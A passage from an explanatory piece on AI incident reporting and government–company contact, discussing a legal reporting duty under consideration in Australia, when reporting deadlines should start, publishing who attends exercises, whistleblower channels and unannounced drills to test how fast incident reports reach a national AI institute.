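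A legal duty to report incidents would make officials less dependent on companies' goodwill. Australia is considering one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. The rules would need to specify when the reporting deadline starts to run. If it ran only from when a company had established the facts, OpenAI could have spent the same month investigating before it told anyone. Starting it at the first reasonable suspicion would alert officials sooner but also give them more false alarms. Under either rule, OpenAI would still have taken weeks to notice the breach.

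Governments can also avoid relying on a single friendship by having several contacts on each side, so that it matters less if one person is too sympathetic or leaves. They could also have one group of officials attend exercises with a company and another decide its penalties, though a small AI institute may not have enough staff to separate the two jobs.

Publishing who attends exercises would let journalists and legislators notice if the same few companies always had access to officials, or if evaluators never attended. It would not reveal what people said in informal conversations, and some companies might stay away. Organizers could name organizations and senior participants but not junior staff. The Paris Call's signatories also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would give officials a source inside a company besides the people they met at an exercise.

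Some ways of improving contact between AI companies and governments don't require anyone to become close. A government could arrange an unannounced drill in which a company's night staff report an invented incident, then time how long the report takes to reach the national AI institute. OpenAI plans to centralize its incident response, and a drill like this could also show whether outsiders can reach the new team. Repeating it every few months with different shifts would reveal phone numbers that no longer work and contacts who have left.
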